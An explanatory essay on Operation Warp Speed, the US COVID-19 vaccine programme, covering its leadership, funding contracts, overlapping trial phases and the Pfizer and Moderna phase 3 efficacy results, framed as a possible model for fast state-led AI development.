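# Operation Warp Speed as a Model for Fast, State-Led AI Development That Keeps Safety Testing

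## What was Operation Warp Speed?

Operation Warp Speed was a United States government programme to speed up the development, manufacture and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. The health and defence departments ran it jointly from May 2020 to February 2021. According to BioCentury, critics pointed out when it began that nobody had ever taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years. The first Americans outside a trial were vaccinated on 14 December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

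People now cite the programme well outside medicine. American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed* recommends the same kind of organisation for other technological and manufacturing problems. Supporters of a fast, state-led push on artificial intelligence (AI) cite Operation Warp Speed as proof that a government can move quickly and still keep its safety tests.

The comparison raises the general question of whether a state's urgency, especially when its military takes part, has to weaken safety practice. There is reason to fear that it does, because a government that pays for a product, sets the deadline and also rules on its safety has a motive to approve it. At the launch, President Donald Trump likened the programme to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Introduces ‘Warp Speed’ Leaders to Hasten Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020) quotes his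 explanation: "That means big and that means fast."

The programme is the best-known apparent counterexample. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised in *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) that doing several steps at once "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk." The programme's chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, told the Defense Department writer Lisa Simunaci, in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, that his team had worked out "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't." Judging that claim requires knowing how vaccines are usually developed.

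### How a vaccine normally reaches the public

Vaccine development ordinarily begins with laboratory research, which commonly takes 10 to 15 years, according to *How Vaccines are Developed and Approved for Use* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Researchers then test the candidate vaccine on animals to see whether it provokes an immune response and appears safe enough to try on people. Before the first human trial, the developer must send these results and details of how it makes the vaccine to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines. The FDA has 30 days to object.

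Human trials come in three phases, which the FDA sets out in *Vaccine Development*:

- **Phase 1** has 20 to 100 volunteers, mostly healthy. Researchers raise the dose and watch for bad reactions.
- **Phase 2** has hundreds of volunteers of varying age and health. Researchers compare doses, measure the immune response and record the common short-term side effects, usually against a control group.
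- **Phase 3** has thousands. Chance decides who gets the vaccine and who gets a placebo or other control, and researchers count how many people in each group fall ill. Less common side effects have a chance to show up here, simply because there are more people for them to show up in.

The phases may overlap, but companies usually run them one after another, partly because of money. Two vaccine companies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that each phase is expensive, especially the later ones, and that each helps show whether the next is worth paying for. GAO reported this in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the fullest official account of the vaccine work. So the ordinary route is slow partly to protect investors, which has little to do with patients.

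During a phase 3 trial, the volunteers, and normally the staff who treat them, do not know who got the vaccine, so a data and safety monitoring board watches for harm. Its members are experts independent of the people running the trial. They look at the unblinded results at intervals and can recommend stopping early, either because the product is hurting people or because it clearly works. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, written by members of one such board, describes a duty to future patients as well as to those enrolled. Each trial usually has its own board, but the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases appointed a shared one for the programme's trials, with 11 members from the United States, Brazil, South Africa and the United Kingdom, according to ACRP's *DSMB Reports How it Monitored the COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (2021).

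While the trials run, the FDA also examines the factory. Vaccines are made in batches, called lots, and the manufacturer must show that they are consistent. After the trials, the company applies for a licence, which is full permission to market the vaccine. The FDA weighs the trial results and manufacturing data together, sometimes after a public meeting of outside advisers, whose advice is not binding. Even a licensed manufacturer may not ship a lot until the FDA releases it. The FDA and CDC continue to monitor for rare or late side effects once the public is using the vaccine.

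An emergency use authorization is temporary and separate from a licence. The FDA can grant one for an unlicensed product during a declared emergency if no adequate approved alternative is available. The legal standard is lower than for a licence. The FDA must find that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for more than the law required, as FactCheck.org explains in *Why were the COVID-19 vaccines authorized on an emergency basis*. It wanted phase 3 results in which at least half of the vaccinated volunteers had two months of follow-up after their last dose, as it stated in *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained*. A licence application typically includes at least six months of follow-up.

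### Who ran it

Two health officials came up with the programme. Robert Kadlec was the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response, and Peter Marks directed the FDA centre that regulates vaccines. Marks, a Star Trek fan, chose the name. In April 2020 the two men wrote a proposal for the health secretary, Alex Azar, who took it to the White House and brought in the Department of Defense.

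Slaoui, the chief adviser, had been chairman of global vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). The chief operating officer, General Gustave Perna, came from the Army Materiel Command and knew supply chains. Both answered to a board that included the health and defence secretaries and White House officials. American Affairs compares this arrangement to the management of a drug company.

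The FDA's role was a little awkward from the start. One of its senior regulators had helped design the programme, and HHS listed the agency as a partner in June 2020. But by January 2021 HHS had revised its fact sheet, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, which no longer named the FDA as a partner.

Operation Warp Speed's leadership was heavily military. The health news site STAT obtained an organisation chart from July 2020 that showed some 90 leaders, about two-thirds of them from the Defense Department, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Military personnel make up lion’s share of Operation Warp Speed leaders*. KFF Health News' *Military Deeply Embedded In 'Operation Warp Speed' Leadership* (2020) noted that military personnel on the chart far outnumbered civilian scientists. A spokesperson replied that at least 600 health department officials, most of them not on the chart, also worked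 on the programme. Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, testimony to the Senate, counted a team of 100 service members and defence civilians.

The division of labour matters more than the headcount. Health department experts led vaccine development, while the defence side worked on supply, production and distribution. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the programme asked for 16 defence staff to fill in as quality controllers at two plants that could not hire fast enough. Military personnel did not decide whether a vaccine worked. The programme is therefore good evidence about having soldiers run the logistics of a rushed project, but much weaker evidence about having them control the testing as well.

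### Six candidates on three technologies

More than 100 COVID-19 vaccines were in development in the spring of 2020. Officials picked 14 and planned to narrow them to about seven. To qualify, a candidate needed solid animal or early human data, a realistic chance of entering phase 3 between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could yield more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

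According to GAO, Operation Warp Speed supported six vaccine candidates using three technologies. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions in a tiny particle of fat. The body's cells follow these instructions to make the virus's "spike" protein, and the immune system learns to recognise the virus from it. Viral-vector vaccines deliver the instructions inside a different virus that can no longer reproduce. Protein vaccines contain the purified spike protein and an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response.

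The protein method was well established in vaccines such as those for hepatitis B. GAO describes the other two methods as new to licensed vaccines, although Johnson & Johnson's Ebola vaccine, which uses a viral vector, already had European approval. Officials deliberately backed all three technologies so that a safety or manufacturing problem with one would not make the whole effort fail.

| Developer | Technology | Doses per person | Federal money announced | Start of phase 3 |
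|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 2 | up to $1.95 billion | 27 July 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 2 | $4.1 billion | 27 July 2020 |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | 2 | up to $1.2 billion | 31 August 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Viral vector | 1 | about $1.5 billion | 22 September 2020 |
| Novavax | Protein | 2 | $1.6 billion | by January 2021 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | 2 | about $2 billion | not by January 2021 |

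The Congressional Research Service (2020) also listed a small seventh contract, worth $38 million, for a vaccine from Merck and the research organisation IAVI that was still in phase 1 trials.

Pfizer's vaccine was one of the two that made the programme famous, but the programme was more a buyer of it than a developer. The money listed for Pfizer in the table was for finished doses, payable if the FDA allowed their use, and the company ran its phase 3 trial without the programme's support, as the Daily Herald reported.

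Figures for the whole programme's funding vary because they count different things at different dates. Congress first directed almost $10 billion to it. By 31 December 2020, the two departments had obligated (legally committed) about $13 billion. The most commonly quoted total is about $18 billion. The review article *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* gives "more than $18 billion" for developing vaccines and buying doses before the trials had finished. In February 2021, Perna said that more than $31 billion in contracts had been awarded. By then, the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses.

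### From sequence to authorization

GAO and HHS supply most of the dates:

- **January 2020:** Scientists publish the genetic sequence of the virus, and vaccine design begins.
- **16 March:** Moderna starts its phase 1 trial.
- **30 March and 16 April:** HHS announces money for Johnson & Johnson and then for Moderna.
- **15 May:** Trump announces Operation Warp Speed.
- **27 July:** Moderna and Pfizer start their phase 3 trials.
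- **15 November:** The monitoring board shares its interim analysis of Moderna's phase 3 trial, which NIAID's *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) made public the next day.
- **11 December:** The FDA authorises the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use.
- **14 December:** Vaccination of the public begins.
- **18 December:** The FDA authorises the Moderna vaccine.

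Moderna was injecting volunteers two months before the programme existed, and federal funding had already begun, so any contribution the programme made was to work already in progress. It beat its own schedule. A Defense Department graphic from August 2020, *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process*, compared a typical 73 months from research to distribution with a planned 14. The Biden administration dropped the name early in 2021, and the partnership continued as the Countermeasures Acceleration Group. *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (Hall and Packard, 2022) uses that name for the later period.

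### The result against the goal

Operation Warp Speed succeeded on timing, with two vaccines authorised by the end of 2020. It was less successful on doses, and the goal for them changed. At the launch, the aim was 300 million doses by January 2021, as CIDRAP's *Trump taps new team to develop, deploy COVID-19 vaccine* reported that day. HHS repeated this target in June, and the Department of Defense graphic gave the date as 1 January. The later version of the fact sheet kept the target of 300 million doses, but only the "initial doses" had to be available by January.

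By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the original target and about 32 percent of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply by the end of March. Under the reworded target, the first deliveries were on time but the full total had not yet been delivered. GAO used this softer wording and still found that the programme had "not yet met its production goals."

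Slaoui had gone further at the launch and forecast a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020. The actual number was a little over 20 million, and BioCentury observed that the forecast was off by a factor of ten. In February 2021, when deliveries had passed 75 million, Perna described the objective as tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and enough for 300 million people by mid-2021. That was a larger quantity than the original target, with a later deadline.

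The obstacles GAO describes were industrial. Too few plants could fill and seal vials, experienced managers were hard to hire, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. The count of 63.7 million doses excludes those that other companies in the programme were already making of candidates still in trials. The government could not take delivery of those doses unless the FDA authorised them.

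## How did the programme save years of development time?

The vaccines were ready on time, although the factories ran late. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2025) puts the normal time for developing a new vaccine at ten years and the programme's at ten months. With the Defense Department's baseline of 73 months, the saving would be a little over five years.

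Operation Warp Speed saved much of the time by closing many of the gaps that companies normally leave between steps to protect their investors. It did this by paying companies to begin work that they might not need.

### Overlapping the trial phases

The pause between phase 2 and phase 3 is the best-documented gap. Officials at one vaccine company told GAO that they might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data, and would meet the FDA about their plan, before starting phase 3. For their COVID-19 vaccine, they took three weeks to review the data and begin the move to phase 3. That saved about five months, although this is one company's account and others may have saved less. *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives the same two figures but credits a faster review by the FDA. GAO's version, in which the company shortened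 its own review, is safer to rely on because it came from the company.

Companies also overlapped trial phases. Every company in the programme that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1. All six still collected safety and immune-response data from a small number of people first, as they normally would. Researchers had overlapped phases in the same way during an Ebola epidemic in Africa, when they had to measure a vaccine's efficacy while people were still catching the disease.

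The main risk of overlapping trial phases is financial, since a company may spend heavily on a phase 3 trial of a vaccine that the full phase 1 results would have ruled out. But volunteers bear some of the risk too, because thousands of them receive the vaccine before researchers have finished following the first few dozen. HHS's promise of more financial risk but no more "product risk" therefore holds better for the public, who received the vaccines after the main phase 3 results, than for the people in the trials.

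At least half of the six companies also began phase 1 before completing certain animal safety and efficacy studies. Some relied on results from other vaccines that used the same technology, and some ran the animal studies alongside the human ones. One company had more than ten earlier toxicology studies of its technology, none of which had raised a safety concern, and it considered separate COVID-19 studies unnecessary before starting human trials. The FDA's June 2020 guidance allowed companies to use data from related vaccines where law and science permitted it. Some companies also used animal studies that did not follow good laboratory practice, the federal quality rules for such research. In January 2021, a few animal studies were still running on vaccines that had already reached late-stage human trials.

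One company stopped looking for the smallest dose that would work. Instead, it chose a tolerable dose that produced a good immune response and had the best chance of protecting people, accepting that it might be more than they needed. This is a sensible way to avoid a failed trial, but when vaccine is scarce, a larger dose means fewer people vaccinated from the same batch. D'Souza and colleagues cite simulations by Więcek and colleagues (2022) in which giving smaller doses to more people could have saved lives, even if each dose protected considerably less well.

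### Making vaccine before the results

A drug company normally waits for approval before it invests heavily in production. Building or converting a vaccine plant can take months or years. If this work begins only after the trials, few doses are available for a long time after approval.

At-risk manufacturing removes the wait for production after the trials. A company equips its factory and starts making doses while the trials are running, and it loses what it spent if the vaccine fails. Few companies would take that risk with their own money, so the government paid. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing, although only two had an authorised vaccine.

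Trump compared the programme to the Manhattan Project at its launch, and the comparison was apt. Kadlec, one of the programme's two originators, confirmed in a 2024 interview with D'Souza and colleagues that he and his colleagues had modelled it on the wartime project. The bomb's builders did not know which method of enriching uranium would work, so they pursued three and built large plants for each before they had finished testing.

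This put public money at risk and, to a lesser extent, other products. Experts told GAO that companies were already using most of the world's vaccine-making capacity before the pandemic. Some of the new production therefore needed new plants, and some displaced what existing plants had been making. Rapid expansion can also strain quality control, and a contamination failure at one contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, later ruined a large quantity of vaccine.

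None of this changed the phase 3 trial. If the vaccine failed, the government would be left with useless doses, but nobody outside a trial would have received one. This is the clearest example of the exchange that HHS had promised.

### Paying for attempts and paying for success

A government can pay for innovation in two ways. Push funding covers a developer's costs whether or not the product succeeds. Pull funding rewards the developer only if the product succeeds, for example through a contract to buy vaccine doses once the FDA allows their use.

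Pull funding can cost the government more, even though the government pays nothing for failures. D'Souza and colleagues explain why with an example in which the government wants two companies to develop a vaccine. Each company must spend $1 billion on trials and a factory. One has a 50 percent chance of success, and the other has a 10 percent chance.

Under pull funding, a company will invest only if its expected reward covers its costs:

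- The stronger company needs a reward of at least $1 billion ÷ 0.5 = $2 billion.
- The weaker company needs at least $1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion.

If every successful company gets the same reward, the government must offer $10 billion to attract both. Its expected bill is $10 billion × (0.5 + 0.1) = $6 billion. With push funding, it pays both companies' costs, which total $2 billion. The extra $4 billion goes entirely to the stronger company, which would have taken part for a much smaller reward.

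Push funding has its own weaknesses. Officials may pay for researchers' pet projects and overlook serious contenders, and a company can inflate its costs or charge unrelated ones to the government. A payment per dose gives the company a strong reason to make a vaccine that works and to make a lot of it. Ahuja and colleagues (2021), whose model D'Souza and colleagues draw on, therefore recommended a mixture in which the government covers about 85 percent of costs and the company earns back the rest through sales. D'Souza and colleagues do not calculate the cost of this mixture in their example, but their assumptions imply about $2.6 billion. The government would pay $1.7 billion up front and offer a reward of $1.5 billion, which is enough for the weaker company, with a one-in-ten chance of success, to expect to recover its remaining $150 million in costs.

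| Method | Paid up front to each company | Paid to each company that succeeds | Government's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull only | nothing | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Push only | $1 billion | nothing | $2 billion |
| 85 percent push, 15 percent pull | $0.85 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.6 billion |

GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), which examines the terms of the programme's vaccine contracts, describes Pfizer's as a straightforward purchase. The government agreed to pay $19.50 for each of the first 100 million doses on delivery, but only after the FDA had authorised or licensed the vaccine. If Pfizer abandoned the vaccine because of new safety or efficacy data, the government could end the agreement at no cost. Pfizer took no development money, which let it keep federal officials out of its plants.

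Moderna was a much smaller company and needed cash earlier. HHS gave it $430 million in April 2020 for clinical trials and other development. In August the Defense Department added a $1.2 billion production contract for 100 million doses, at $12.25 each. Moderna received this money in stages as it met agreed milestones, without waiting for authorisation. The other four companies had similar production terms. D'Souza and colleagues class all six purchase contracts as pull funding, but strictly speaking only Pfizer's was, because the other five paid for progress as well as success.

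A company with a guaranteed buyer for its doses may still prefer to install a small production line and deliver slowly. Moderna's contract addressed this with a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. The FDA did so six weeks before the deadline, which made Moderna eligible for about $300 million more.

The contracts also limited the public's losses. For instance, the government could cancel its agreement with AstraZeneca if the FDA put the company's trials on hold for long enough. It would then owe only for the share of the work completed and for reasonable costs of stopping. An FDA objection to a vaccine could therefore also end its funding, which gave the regulator useful leverage on safety.

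The state has a conflict of interest when it invests in a product it also regulates. D'Souza and colleagues suggest that push funding may suit a government because the government can influence the risk it has taken on, for example by relaxing the approval guidelines to make success more likely. This is reasonable as economics, but it treats as an advantage a conflict that makes people distrust state-led projects.

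### Several candidates at once

Most vaccine projects fail. Fewer than 7 percent of candidates with sponsors outside industry get from development to a licence, according to figures that D’Souza and colleagues cite. A government that tries candidates one at a time saves money by stopping at the first success, but it might wait four years for the fourth candidate even if each takes only a year. Developing all four together takes one year, though the government also pays for three that may prove unnecessary.

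The choice of candidates matters as well as the number. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate this with a model of how 20 vaccines might fail. In the model, there is some chance that no vaccine will work against COVID-19, a further chance that a whole technology will fail, and then a chance that an individual candidate will fail for reasons specific to it.

Four of the 20 candidates had the best individual odds, at 28.8 percent each. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be one minus the chance that all four fail:

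1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74.3 percent

However, three of the four candidates used inactivated virus, which is virus killed so that it cannot cause disease. If that technology did not work against COVID-19, all three would fail together. Including this correlation in the model lowers the chance of at least one success to 63.1 percent.

Replacing one of the three with the best mRNA candidate raises the chance that at least one of the four succeeds by 2.7 percentage points, to 65.8 percent. The mRNA candidate's own chance of success is only 21.6 percent, since nobody had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine, but it would probably not fail for the same reasons as the others. With trillions of dollars of pandemic losses at stake, that gain is worth a great deal.

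Companies left to themselves would probably not produce this spread. D'Souza and colleagues borrow an argument from the economists Hopenhayn and Squintani that researchers tend to crowd into the most promising areas, where they partly duplicate one another's work. A government that wants at least one vaccine, whatever its source, has reason to back neglected approaches, up to a point.

Operation Warp Speed chose differently from the example, backing none of the inactivated-virus vaccines, which had the best individual odds in the model. According to GAO, none of its three technologies required growing the COVID-19 virus, which saved time and avoided the hazards of handling it. Four of the six candidates eventually gained some form of regulatory approval in the United States, far more than the model's odds would suggest, and the two mRNA vaccines became dominant.

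Some economists wanted a much larger portfolio. In May 2020, Athey and colleagues called for spending $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccine candidates. In their model, the best set of 20 has an 87.3 percent chance of producing at least one success, with the twentieth candidate adding only about 0.2 percentage points. They argued that even a gain this small, which would normally look like a waste of money, could be worth paying for in a pandemic.

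### Priority orders and quick answers

Money alone could not secure supplies that other customers had already ordered, so the programme also used the 1950 Defense Production Act. The act lets federal agencies put a priority rating on a contract, and the supplier must then fill that order ahead of unrated ones if necessary to meet its delivery date. By December 2020 officials had put ratings on 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies. The Institute for Progress lists tubing, bioreactors and syringes among the goods the programme secured under the act. All six vaccine candidates had priority ratings, including Pfizer's, so Pfizer benefited from the government's legal powers as well as its purchase order.

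Nobody seems to have measured how many weeks the priority ratings saved, and the ratings did not end the shortages of materials. A rating moves one customer to the front of the queue for a scarce part without increasing the supply. That may be the right decision in a pandemic, but the other customers have to wait longer.

Much of the remaining help was the kind that only a government can give. The State Department sped up visas for foreign engineers who had to install and certify equipment, and customs officers hurried shipments through. Each product had a coordination team with specialists from industry and government. According to the Institute for Progress, every federal agency except the FDA had to tell the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer, so companies didn't have to deal with several agencies at once.

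The FDA saved time by telling companies early what evidence it would require. In one case it went from a letter to formal guidance in two weeks, a process that D'Souza and colleagues say usually takes a year. The agency also moved staff onto the vaccine data, gave companies feedback as they worked, and helped agree common endpoints, the outcomes that each phase 3 trial would measure. A company that knows the required evidence in advance is less likely to run the wrong trial and have to repeat it.

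This did not require the FDA to accept weaker evidence, but it did take staff time away from other products. Frequent advice may also make a regulator less independent of the companies it has to judge. Publishing the guidance helped reduce this risk, because outsiders could compare the eventual decision with the stated requirements.

### Which checks gave way

If a vaccine had failed its phase 3 trial, the loss from at-risk manufacturing, purchase contracts and the extra candidates would have been mostly money. A failed trial could still stop a vaccine, and the programme made it less costly for companies to start a trial. Priority orders and rapid FDA advice also left the trials unchanged, though some of the speed came from making other customers and other products wait.

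The changes to animal studies, dose selection and the gaps between phases were different, because they removed or postponed information. The justification was that phase 3 would soon provide better information about what mattered most, and that data from earlier vaccines using the same technologies could supply some of what was missing. That argument is good as long as phase 3 is large and honestly run. It would have been much weaker if phase 3 had also been cut.

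Two further shortcuts concerned how the government spent money and took advice. Amanda Arnold, who interviewed senior officials for a dissertation, describes them in *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The first was the heavy use of "other transaction" agreements, flexible federal contracts exempt from many normal procurement rules. Federal departments had committed $12.5 billion through these agreements by March 2021. Arnold notes that the guide to them has 53 pages, while the general federal procurement rules have 1,988 and the Defense Department's supplement has another 1,338.

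Those thousands of pages exist partly to make spending fair and visible. Under the flexible agreements, losing bidders have fewer ways to dispute a decision, and the public can find it hard to trace the spending, particularly when a third party acts as the contractor. The Defense Department's inspector general had previously reported unclear funding under such agreements.

As a second shortcut, Operation Warp Speed ran without the formal involvement of the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, the standing body that Congress requires to coordinate the federal response to biological threats. A National Academies committee that reviewed the body in 2021 noted that the programme's leaders did not mention it in their meetings with the committee. The programme had become the government's main effort, and a few people at the top made decisions that a group of agencies would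 usually have reached by consensus.

The defence of both choices is that the usual methods would have been too slow. A senior defence official who had served under several administrations told Arnold that normal policymaking meant getting everybody to agree. The official preferred the new arrangement to the H1N1 flu response under President Obama, which health experts had led. An industry executive and a logistics general were "the magic combination," the official said, because they made decisions very quickly. Arnold thinks that flexible contracts were probably appropriate in the crisis, but she worries about what follows if governments come to treat emergency methods as normal and lose the habit of explaining their spending.

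Although the flexible agreements were subject to fewer rules, they still protected the government. GAO found termination clauses in all the production awards it reviewed. Five of the six companies also gave the Defense Department the right to have another manufacturer make their vaccine if they chose to stop production or went bankrupt. Pfizer, which had taken no development money, did not agree to this.

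Neither shortcut let an untested vaccine reach the public. Poor contracting could have wasted money or favoured the wrong company, and a small circle of advisers could have backed the wrong candidates, but the FDA would still have had to rule on any vaccine they chose. Many of the government's other scientific committees also kept meeting. But the people who ran the programme were somewhat less accountable for their spending and decisions, which matters even when the vaccine turns out to be good.

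### How much of the speed belongs to the programme?

Counting the ten months from January 2020 overstates the speed of development because it leaves out decades of earlier research. Researchers had been working on mRNA treatments since the late 1980s. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, found a way to alter mRNA that made it more useful in medicine. In the decade before the pandemic, publicly funded scientists also studied coronaviruses, the fat particles that carry mRNA into cells, and ways to hold a viral protein in a stable shape. When the new virus's genetic sequence appeared, vaccine designers already had most of what they needed.

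The military also began contributing well before General Perna became involved. DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, wanted vaccines that could protect soldiers from unfamiliar diseases at short notice. According to American Affairs, DARPA started funding mRNA vaccine research in 2010 and gave Moderna a $25 million grant in 2013. In 2019 Moderna reported good phase 1 results for an mRNA vaccine against the chikungunya virus. D'Souza and colleagues place mRNA vaccines just before the pandemic at about step 6 or 7 on a nine-step scale of technological maturity.

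This kind of preparation seems to matter a lot. During the Second World War, a US commission produced the country's first licensed flu vaccine in less than two years, after scientists had spent the 1930s laying the groundwork. But crash programmes in the 1940s against anthrax and other poorly understood pathogens failed. Slaoui and his vaccine lead, Matthew Hepburn, accepted that Operation Warp Speed did not need to do fundamental research. Arnold says it may have been a "lucky break" that usable science arrived just when it was needed, and warns that the same approach could disappoint in an emergency where the science isn't ready.

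The science behind mRNA vaccines had been available for some time, but nobody had brought one to market. Dan Wattendorf, who started DARPA's mRNA programme, told American Affairs that the big drug companies had not wanted to spend billions on a new manufacturing process that would disrupt their existing vaccine business. In his view, DARPA had reduced the technical risk but had not supplied the capital to manufacture at scale. The government provided that capital only when the pandemic came. He had reservations about this too, saying that "reactive emergency funding is not a predictive way to plan."

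Pfizer is the strongest evidence against giving the programme most of the credit. It took no federal money for development and still obtained the first authorisation, so a large company with enough capital evidently did not need push funding to develop a vaccine at this speed. But Pfizer did have a guaranteed $1.95 billion sale, priority for supplies and a regulator that had set other work aside. The record does not show how much later it would have finished without them.

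The case that the programme saved time is stronger for Moderna, which might not have been able to raise enough money within a few months for a huge trial and a national supply of vaccine. But the programme can't be credited with starting Moderna's work, since the company's first trial and its federal funding both came before it.

The programme also tried to speed up treatments and diagnostic tests with many of the same tools, including backing several candidates at once and manufacturing before the trials had finished. D'Souza and colleagues call the record mixed. The testing effort eventually helped to make more than 840 million tests available, but the virus soon evolved and made the antibody treatments less effective. These efforts had smaller budgets and looser management than the vaccine work, so the comparison is not a fair test of the method, but it does make it hard to believe that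 the tools alone were enough.

It is reasonable to credit decades of research with the vaccines' rapid design and quick arrival in human trials, and the programme with much of what came next, especially for Moderna. The government funded large trials, supported production while they were running and helped to remove obstacles.

### What the time was worth

Estimates of the benefit are enormous, but they do not all measure the same thing. D’Souza and colleagues cite an estimate by Steele and colleagues (2022) that vaccination prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital admissions in the United States in its first ten months. At the government's standard value of $11.3 million per life, the deaths alone come to about $2.7 trillion. The Institute for Progress gives 140,000 lives and $1.8 trillion for the shorter period up to May 2021. (D’Souza and Stapp, two of the four authors of the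 2025 paper, work at the Institute for Progress, so the two sources are not really separate verdicts on the programme.)

Both figures measure what the vaccines achieved. Operation Warp Speed deserves credit for all of it only if no vaccine would have been available during those months without the programme, which is doubtful, at least for Pfizer's vaccine.

A better measure is the value of getting the same doses sooner. D'Souza and colleagues report, based on the model by Ahuja and colleagues, that at-risk investment reduced the harm to the United States by $390 billion if it made the programme's production capacity available three months earlier. The gain would have been $560 billion with about twice the capacity, which the model found to be the best amount. The three months are an assumption, but the figure gives a sense of scale.

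Kadlec and another official, Paul Mango, have put the programme's cost at between $26 billion and $30 billion, well above the usual estimate of $18 billion. The higher cost hardly affects whether the programme was worth the money. If the $390 billion gain accrued evenly over the three months, each week was worth about $30 billion, enough to cover even the highest estimate of the whole budget.

This is why D'Souza and colleagues argue that in a crisis it is much worse to spend too little than too much. They cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day. A few billion dollars wasted on a failed vaccine, or the cost of an unused factory, is small by comparison.

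The same arithmetic could also lead a government to skip the phase 3 trial. Pfizer's vaccine was authorised about four and a half months after its trial began, and at $26 billion a day, those months look like the most expensive part of the effort. More money could pay for faster recruitment and for doses to be ready when the trial ended, but the trial could not produce a result until enough volunteers had caught the disease. The high infection rate in late 2020 brought that result forward more than any contract did.

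## What did the phase 3 trials test, and what was left unfinished?

Most of the shortcuts before phase 3 were defensible only because a large, honest phase 3 trial would follow. Two such trials, one run by Pfizer and BioNTech and the other by Moderna, supported the December 2020 authorizations. They provided very strong evidence that the vaccines prevented illness, but almost none about what might happen much more than three months after the second dose, because no volunteer had been followed for that long.

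### The design

Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled 43,548 people aged 16 and over at 152 sites, 130 of them in the United States. A computer system randomly assigned half of them to two injections of the vaccine, 21 days apart, and the other half to two injections of a saltwater placebo. Moderna's trial had the same basic form, but enrolled 30,420 adults at 99 American sites and left 28 days between injections (Baden, El Sahly and colleagues, 2020, *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*).

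Random assignment matters because people who seek out a new vaccine may be more careful or more exposed than those who don't. It makes two groups of this size nearly alike in age, health and habits, so a large difference in illness between them almost certainly comes from the vaccine.

Both trials used the usual blinding. At Moderna's sites, the pharmacists and vaccinators knew who was getting the vaccine, but they had no other role in the trial. A separate committee that didn't know the assignments judged which illnesses counted as COVID-19.

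Many volunteers could probably guess whether they had received the vaccine or the placebo. After the second injection, 79 percent of Moderna's vaccine group had general reactions such as fatigue or headache, against 37 percent of the placebo group. People who guessed that they had the vaccine might have taken more risks, making it look less effective, or ignored a mild cough, making it look more effective. Neither effect seems likely to have produced a difference as large as the one the trials found.

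The main endpoint in both trials was COVID-19 with symptoms and a positive laboratory test. Pfizer required one symptom, such as a fever or a new cough. Moderna required two general symptoms or one sign of respiratory illness. Pfizer started counting cases seven days after the second dose and Moderna 14 days after, and both excluded people with signs of earlier infection from the main analysis. The headline results therefore measured protection against illness and gave little evidence about transmission or infection without symptoms, which both companies still had to study.

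GAO reviewed four of the programme's trial protocols and found them fairly typical. The trials enrolled mostly healthy adults and excluded children, pregnant women and people with certain illnesses. This is usual for a first large trial, but the results may not apply to the people left out.

### From cases to efficacy

Vaccine efficacy compares how often people fell ill in the two groups:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness in the vaccinated group ÷ rate of illness in the placebo group)

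The rates have to allow for how long researchers followed each person, so they use person-years. One person followed for a year contributes one person-year, and so do twelve people followed for a month each. Pfizer's main analysis covered 2,214 person-years in the vaccinated group, with 8 cases, and 2,222 in the placebo group, with 162 cases:

- **Vaccinated group:** 8 ÷ 2,214 = 3.6 cases per 1,000 person-years
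- **Placebo group:** 162 ÷ 2,222 = 72.9 cases per 1,000 person-years
- **Efficacy:** 1 − (3.6 ÷ 72.9) = 95 percent

The same calculation with Moderna's published rates gives 94.2 percent. Baden and colleagues reported 94.1 percent, using a statistical model that also accounts for the volunteers' age and health risks.

| | Pfizer/BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers enrolled | 43,548 | 30,420 |
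| Cases, vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases, placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Cases per 1,000 person-years, vaccine group | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Cases per 1,000 person-years, placebo group | 72.9 | 56.5 |
| Efficacy | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 95 percent uncertainty range | 90.3–97.6% | 89.3–96.8% |
| Severe cases, vaccine against placebo | 1 against 9 | 0 against 30 |

The gap of about one percentage point between the two vaccines does not show that either worked better, because the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely and the companies defined a case differently. An efficacy of 95 percent means that the rate of illness was 95 percent lower in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group, not that 5 percent of vaccinated people fell ill. In Pfizer's main analysis, fewer than one in 2,000 vaccinated people fell ill during the weeks of follow-up.

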